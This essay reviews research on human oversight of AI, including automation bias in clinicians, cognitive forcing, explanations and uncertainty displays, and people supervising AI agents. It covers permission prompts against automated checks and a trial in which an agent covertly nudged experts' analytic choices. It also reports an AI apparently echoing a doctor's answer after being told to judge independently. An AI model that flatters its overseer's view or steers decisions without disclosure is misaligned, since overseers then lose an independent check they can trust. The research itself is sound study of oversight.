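But their participants were not judges, and a prediction is only part of a judge's decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that a judge may see things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but may also be swayed by fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. An experiment with simple case descriptions removes both that useful information and much of the noise, so it could make human judgment look worse or better than it is in court.

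Green and Chen (2020) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that seeing a risk score could change how much weight people gave to risk in their decisions. A score might therefore make someone's predictions more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, for instance if she starts to neglect the defendant's interest in staying free.

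### An accurate lie detector that people disbelieved

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of people trusting a machine too little, whereas discussion of human oversight tends to focus on people who trust machines too much. The 373 online participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, half of which were lies. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, which the researchers had simulated to be right either 54% or 89% of the time. Both the participants and the detector answered on a scale from certain lie to certain truth.

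The researchers used the area under the curve to measure how well each set of ratings separated lies from true accounts. This is the chance that a randomly chosen lie is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen true account, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, while the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. The weak detector scored 0.54 alone and the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

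Participants mainly departed from the accurate detector when it called an account a lie, moving the rating about 17 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved the rating less than 3 points the other way. People who thought they were better than the detector departed from it more. Their confidence was misplaced, since ordinary people detected lies at about chance in earlier research. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people usually assume others are honest and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

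The title's claim about *confident* judgments needs qualifying. Participants did move further from confident accusations than from hesitant ones, but a confident verdict sits near the end of the scale and leaves more room to move. Someone who changes "certainly a lie" to "probably a lie" still agrees with the detector. The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. Neither point accounts for the participants' lower overall score. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the ratings, so softening every verdict without changing that order would have left the score at 0.90.

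People in the experiment would have done better by accepting the detector's ratings, but no group worked unaided, so we can't tell whether the detector helped them. Outside the laboratory, the same reluctance to accuse could be sensible. Suppose the detector is right about 89% of lies and 89% of true statements, but only one statement in 100 is a lie. Of 10,000 statements, it would flag 89 lies and 1,089 true ones, so about 92% of its accusations would be false. A caseworker who hesitates to believe a fraud flag may have learned this caution from experience, even though it would seem a mistake in an experiment where half the statements are lies.

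### When the combination beat both

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that people working with GPT-4o were more accurate than either people or GPT-4o alone. They analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama raised it by 16 points, even though Llama alone was less accurate than the average person.

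Llama helped more than we would expect if people had only copied the models' answers. People also improved on questions that the models couldn't solve alone. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong, the pair did 4.6 points better than the more accurate partner. This is hard to explain as choosing between two existing answers, so some of the gain seems to have come from the conversation, in which people could ask for steps, test them and point out mistakes.

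Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't reply. People with AI again beat both baselines on average, but they achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible from always picking the right partner. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who had worked alone. Most overseers also get one-way advice, like a loan officer who sees "refuse" and a list of reasons. Her catch rate depends on the cases the AI gets wrong, which is where such advice did harm in the experiment.

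Skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at solving problems alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had or needed tended to do better with the AI, but not when working alone. An organisation that chooses its overseer by how well people decide alone may therefore be selecting for the wrong skill. The link between this awareness and performance is only a correlation, and a clear message may help whether or not its writer has considered what information the model has or needs.

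The result is limited in two ways. The two models date from 2024 and were far weaker than those available in late 2026, and a person can add little to a model that answers nearly every question correctly. The comparison may also slightly favor the pair, because a conversation gives the model several chances to revise its answer. A stricter test would compare the pair with a model that had checked its own work for as many turns.

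A formula can also combine human and machine judgments, without any conversation between them. In a study of fetal brain scans, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, the formula gave equal weight to the AI's probability and a senior doctor's stated confidence. The result was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% for senior doctors and 97% for the AI. The AI's figure is an average over several sets of scans, so the comparison may not be exact, and in a test of 100 cases one percentage point is a single case. Still, nobody has to decide whom to believe, a step at which people often fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that statistically combining independent human and machine judgments has well-documented gains. But with this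 method the doctor can no longer simply overrule the machine.

People and AI can also divide the task. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which they handled different parts of the work did better against both baselines. That result is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. The earlier 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a division fixed in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant.

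In these experiments, the person and the algorithm usually judge the same case from the same material, so the person rarely has information the machine lacks. A caseworker who can phone the claimant and ask about a strange entry can get such information, so she could contribute more than these results suggest. If she only reads the model's inputs on a screen, the experiments describe her situation fairly well.

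### Amateurs, short sessions and low stakes

Many participants in these experiments are online workers with no training in the task, so the results could understate how well professionals would work with AI. *AutoAnalysis* compared people using AI with people working alone, and found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. In the 2024 analysis, however, the type of participant made no significant difference to whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone.

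Professionals working with an AI also often fail to beat the AI alone. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared decisions on five clinical cases. Physicians alone scored an average of 28.97, the AI alone 33.80 and physicians with the AI 33.62. The physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. Together with the 52 clinical studies, this result makes it hard to attribute the overall pattern to amateur participants.

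The objection to short sessions is stronger. Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went. In those conditions, people working with AI had an average *g* of 0.12 relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, compared with −0.17 without feedback. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations; the averages were then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones to trust.

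None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways, and the estimates are imprecise. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Someone who learns this perfectly will only match the AI's accuracy. To exceed it, they must learn where the AI fails, which takes longer if it rarely does.

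Feedback is also scarce in many of the jobs where human oversight matters most, such as lending. Experiments without feedback may therefore underestimate what people could achieve but still reflect fairly well what many overseers do achieve. A hospital that later learns the true diagnosis can train its overseers more easily than a lender or a welfare office can.

The effect of low stakes is harder to assess. Loconte and colleagues paid participants £1.80 for a session of typically about 16 minutes, and their answers had no legal consequences for anyone. Real consequences might make people more careful, but they could equally make them more afraid to overrule a machine or to accept its accusation. Studies closer to practice don't settle this either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than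 what happened to patients.

### Rare, severe errors

Average accuracy counts severe and minor errors equally, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose a machine makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, and ten of them are severe, each doing as much harm as 100 ordinary ones. The total harm is 490 + 1,000 = 1,490 units. A reviewer adds a net 200 ordinary errors but catches eight of the severe ones. Accuracy drops from 95% to about 93%, yet the harm falls to 690 + 200 = 890 units. Catching two of the ten severe errors would be enough to offset the ordinary errors she adds.

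The experiments on average accuracy can't show whether overseers catch rare, severe errors. If a severe error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a participant who judges 30 cases has about a 3% chance of seeing one. Even an experiment with 200 participants would produce only about six such sightings, too few to reliably estimate how often people catch these errors. Averages can also improve while serious mistakes remain. Wang and colleagues found that working with a language model improved the quality of clinical documents, but that factual error rates were roughly 26% to 36%.

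The pooled results count against the claim that adding a person usually improves the decisions of a machine that is more accurate than the person, but they leave open whether a person can prevent disastrous errors. That also needs evidence, because a severe error isn't necessarily obvious. A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer about a hotel review might notice a drug dose ten times too high, or might accept that too. Experiments could test this by planting severe errors among the machine's answers.

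## Experiments on error detection: do overseers notice when the machine is wrong?

To measure how often people catch a machine's errors, researchers give participants a series of cases with advice that supposedly comes from an AI, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often participants still answer correctly. Many recent experiments of this kind tested doctors, so they are less open to the objection that online amateurs are not real overseers.

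### Why people miss a machine's errors

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant leaves its operators with the tasks they are least prepared for. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand get out of practice, but they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

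Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments and concluded that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to some problems in a power station, but no alarm sounds when a bank's model wrongly refuses a loan. Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer uses more information than the operator can handle in the time available, she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

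Automation bias can lead even someone who is wide awake to stop looking for other evidence once she sees the machine's output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes aviation research by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who found that automated cues made people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they had. A doctor may act on a false alert, or may miss a tumour because the machine didn't flag it.

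Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, even if she then examines the case herself. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed students, but the agents largely denied it. Bad advice from a person can have the same effect as bad advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

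Most experiments with planted errors are short and contain many errors. They therefore test automation bias and anchoring fairly well, but reveal little about vigilance over a long shift in which almost nothing goes wrong.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors and medical students would notice an AI malfunctioning. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with pictures of the sound waves, and judged them normal or abnormal with the help of the AI's classification.

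The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. In fact, they had set its verdicts by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the final block, they paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, then saw the verdict and could revise their answer. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, in which people must form their own judgment before they see or accept the machine's.

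Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was right 90% of the time in the first block, so participants must have changed at least 9% of its right answers. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so participants caught 58% of its errors, while copying it would have scored 0%. Among those who judged first, accuracy before seeing the AI's verdicts stayed roughly level throughout the experiment. From the second block on, assisted accuracy was below that level.

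Judging first brought no visible benefit here. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's verdict first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The effect of the order varied significantly between blocks, but going by the published figures, the gap in the last block is less than two standard errors, so it would be rash to conclude that judging first does harm.

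Only six participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%). Yet participants had rejected more than half of the AI's verdicts in the last block. Someone can override a series of wrong outputs, attribute each one to a difficult case, and never report that the machine is broken.

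One possible reason is that participants' self-rated confidence in their own answers fell earlier in the experiment than their trust in the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence dropped even before they saw the AI's verdict, although their unaided accuracy hadn't changed. Nobody told them the right answers, so when they disagreed with the AI, either could have been wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

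The researchers also list several limits. More than a third of the participants were still students, although experience made no difference to the results. The task was only one part of a diagnosis, without a patient, vital signs or other clinical information. The AI deteriorated in the same order for everyone, so the design can't rule out effects of order. It also deteriorated quickly, while real faults may be subtler or come and go. The design can't separate the effect of an AI that was always wrong from the effect of the mismatched pictures. The researchers expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder in a real clinic.

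Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging oversight against the performance of either the AI alone or the doctor alone. Participants did worse than the AI alone when the AI was good, and worse than the doctor alone when it was bad.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In an older experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people caught a smaller share of the errors. The 27 radiologists in the study assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and a supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

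| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. The supposed AI was right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced group did better than they would have by copying it, and only slightly. Members of that group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. Experience helped, but these five people still miscategorized more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

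The radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated the same 12 images alone. In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, but the result suggests that a machine can mislead people by failing to flag a problem as well as by giving wrong advice.

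### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

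The group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These scores average all six cases, but the advice on three of them was sound for both groups. If each error harmed only the case it concerned, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

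The comparison group had good advice, so the trial doesn't establish that bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered their accuracy below its unaided level. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* concludes that this can happen when the advice is wrong often enough and clinicians trust the system highly.

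Doctors also miss errors in text they only have to approve. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and co-authors in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, which suggests a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%.

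In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would learn to distrust a bad system once they saw what happened to their patients. The study used 105 doctors and a fictitious drug. An AI labelled half of 60 imaginary patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

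The doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer for both was 50. The label seems to have shaped the evidence they collected. On average, a doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to see how such patients fared without the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors did not realise this.

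In Berger and colleagues' analysis, the feedback associated with better results told participants whether an answer was right. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study had the harder task of working out from a series of recoveries whether the labels meant anything.

### Making people judge first

The best-known trial in favour of cognitive forcing, which means presenting advice in a form that interrupts easy acceptance, is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They gave 199 online participants AI advice either with an ordinary explanation or with cognitive forcing, for example by making them decide first. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with the explanations. Participants liked the most effective versions least, a trade-off that *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also emphasises. This matters because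 staff look for ways around a tool that annoys them.

Schlicker and colleagues' experiment is strong contrary evidence because it tested people with medical training and directly measured how often they caught errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another contrary trial, in which 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

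The results differ partly because the studies used different comparison groups. The 2021 trial compared cognitive forcing with explanations, which can make people more likely to accept the machine's answer, while Schlicker and colleagues compared it with seeing the verdict first. The task probably matters more. Judging first gives a person an answer of her own but no new evidence for choosing between it and the machine's. If she can look something up or check a calculation, disagreeing with the machine gives her a reason to do so. A doctor who has already replayed a faint heart murmur three times can only choose between her own judgment and the AI's, and may choose the AI's because of its advertised 96%.

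Cognitive forcing may also worsen decisions when the advice is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to use a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Overall scores were 85% for those who saw the AI first and 82% for those who judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. This advantage is only weak evidence about error detection, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group.

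Their transcripts revealed an unexpected problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. The clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its responses suggested that it didn't. If an AI adapts its opinion to the doctor's, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right. A simple fix would be to withhold the doctor's answer until the AI has given its own.

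### Explanations

An explanation should help an overseer if it exposes the step where the machine went wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. In the study, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the other groups a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

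Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors using the reasoning to spot the model's mistakes, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support that. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model about 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only its diagnosis, so the reasoning didn't noticeably help them catch errors. It seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%).

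By contrast, radiologists in the same trial who saw the ranked list repeated the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, and were not significantly more accurate than those working alone. The comparison between formats is imperfect because the model made different mistakes in each. Still, five plausible diagnoses can make it seem that the right answer must be among them, so the list may have discouraged radiologists from considering others, even though it looks more cautious than a single diagnosis.

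Explanations probably help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task. A box around a suspicious patch on a scan meets that condition because the radiologist can look at the patch. A fluent argument for a rare diagnosis may not, because checking it takes much the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* says that under time pressure an explanation can anchor people to the machine's account of the problem and make the machine's errors harder to notice.

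An explanation of a loan refusal could pass this test if it identified the payslip that the applicant's low income figure came from, because the loan officer could open the payslip and check the figure. A list of factors and their weights is harder for her to check.

### Displayed uncertainty

If a machine signalled which of its answers were doubtful, an overseer could concentrate on those. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. These physicians scored 7.6 points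 higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it can't separate their effects. The light probably had the larger effect, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which answer to doubt. Schlicker and colleagues' participants also knew their AI's general accuracy, and knowing it may have made them trust a failing system for longer.

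Also, the light showed the average rating of three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own uncertainty, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice. That may be a very good idea, but testing it with planted errors could make it look more effective than it is. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, and other models capable of the right diagnosis could easily detect the errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, the other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

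In contrast to this trial, Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled result showed no significant average benefit from displaying an AI's confidence. One reason may be that many systems are confident when they are wrong, so the display doesn't alert overseers to those errors. Another possible reason is that Qazi and colleagues made half of the advice wrong, which gave a warning light far more chances to help than it would have with a machine that errs once in 100 cases.

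### Training

The evidence for training is mostly indirect. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians solved difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model made no measurable difference (76% against 74%), although the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work suggests stronger benefits when physicians also receive training in AI. One trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, involved 60 licensed physicians, but because all of them were trained, it can test the effect of access to a model but not the effect of training.

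The 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still followed bad advice, so training doesn't make doctors immune to it. But this study also lacked an untrained group, so nobody knows whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

Experiments on warnings are more discouraging. Requarth describes one in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted in the direction of the bias, and warning them beforehand made no difference. In another study, people who knew more about AI were more confident about their answers to law school admission questions but worse at judging how well they had done. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat confidence after a course as proof that the course worked.

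General training may help people get more out of good advice without helping them recognise bad advice. A doctor who learns to write better prompts benefits when the model can answer correctly, but she can't tell whether a particular diagnosis is invented just from knowing that models make things up. Practice on a system's typical mistakes, with the right answers shown afterwards, seems more likely to help overseers catch errors. A trial could test this by giving the practice to a randomly chosen half of the overseers and comparing the share of new errors each group catches.

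### From planted errors to daily work

Laboratory experiments use unrealistically high error rates to keep the number of cases manageable. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 independent errors. If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases, people have to review about 10,000 cases to see 100 errors. Researchers instead made 30% of the mammogram suggestions and half of ChatGPT's recommendations wrong.

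Such experiments can show that competent people follow wrong advice, and randomisation can show that an aid changes how often they do so. They can't establish what share of errors staff at a particular hospital or bank would catch, and the laboratory figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high because frequent errors might make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, where a long run of correct answers lulls them. This lulling may be even stronger for someone approving an AI agent's actions one after another. But the figure could also be too low, because participants don't have the patient in front of them, a colleague to ask or a real reason to worry about being wrong.

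Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Machines tend to make mistakes on confusing cases, where the person is struggling too. A planted error may be easier to catch than a natural one if a researcher inserts it into an easy case, or harder if an expert has made it plausible.

Studies closer to practice suggest that catch rates vary widely with the task. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. Human review did better with notes produced by speech recognition, where *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In both settings the reviewer can check the output against an independent source, such as the heart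 tracing or what the doctor remembers saying. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that specialists were adopting a chatbot's assessments wholesale. The researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and did little better than chance. This is some evidence against routine copying, but a doctor whose notes look normal could still accept a rare, dangerous mistake from the chatbot.

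## Trials and usage data on people supervising AI agents

The supervisor of an AI agent has far more to check than a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis, who has one case, one suggestion and usually one right answer. A coding agent, for example, plans a job, runs commands, edits files, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. It may ask permission before some of these steps, and the work it delivers at the end depends on all of them.

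Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the supervisor is usually also the user. She is trying to finish her own work while she authorises actions, judges whether they are safe and keeps track of a plan that may change. To do this properly she would have to follow the agent's reasoning and its choice and use of tools, but the agent produces all this faster than she can read it.

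Small risks also add up over a long run. Suppose one action in 1,000 would do serious damage, and an agent takes 200 actions per run. With no checks, about 18% of runs would include at least one damaging action. A supervisor who caught half of the damaging actions would still let at least one through in nearly 10% of runs.

Many of an agent's other choices have no single right answer, so nobody can calculate a catch rate for them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Researchers at the company, which makes the AI model Claude, tested whether experts really make those decisions.

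### An agent whose opinions came from a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

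The analysis involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with both options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
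| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts didn't know the agent had an assigned leaning.

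A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so if the agent had no influence, the analysts would have chosen that option about half the time. On the first four decisions, they chose it 86% of the time. An option was therefore chosen 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival.

The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 points, and it was statistically uncertain (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices could affect the recommendation too. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and whether the estimate met that threshold might depend on how productivity was measured. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned leanings on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This is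 suggestive, but 50 analysts is a small sample for 16 possible combinations of leanings.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already chosen a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The agent influenced analysts without trickery, by making a good case for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other.

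When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These figures are weaker evidence of unconscious influence than they may appear, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it without saying who suggested it. Some of the agent's arguments were probably also standard ones that anyone choosing that option might give. But a manager reading these justifications would have had little chance of discovering how much the agent had contributed.

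Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from adjusting their analysis to fit the results, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

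The trial also has limits unrelated to its registration date. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. An agricultural economist might have had stronger views on how to measure productivity. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides, but even without an assigned leaning it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same agent, their analyses could agree because it tends to make the same choices, and a reader could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

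Using the agent also had benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. Only 11 people worked without AI, so 55% means six of them. The researchers also did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or motivation. Still, the gap is large enough that the agent probably prevented some errors.

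The agent may therefore have improved the analyses while taking over many of the decisions in them. Whether oversight failed depends on the analyst's purpose. Both options were defensible, so accepting the agent's suggestion was not a mistake, and an analyst with no strong preference could reasonably do so to save time. But if the cooperative wanted a second, independent judgment, it mostly didn't get one.

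Expertise may protect people better when the agent's work can be clearly wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science thought aloud while using an agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even if they finished less. In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Knowing the subject helps people recognise a bad answer, but may give them little reason to question a good answer when there is another good one.

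### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would replace most of these requests with an automated check by default. It published the data behind the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

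Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the check had allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the check let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed. They tended to miss the same commands as the check, so they added little as a backup.

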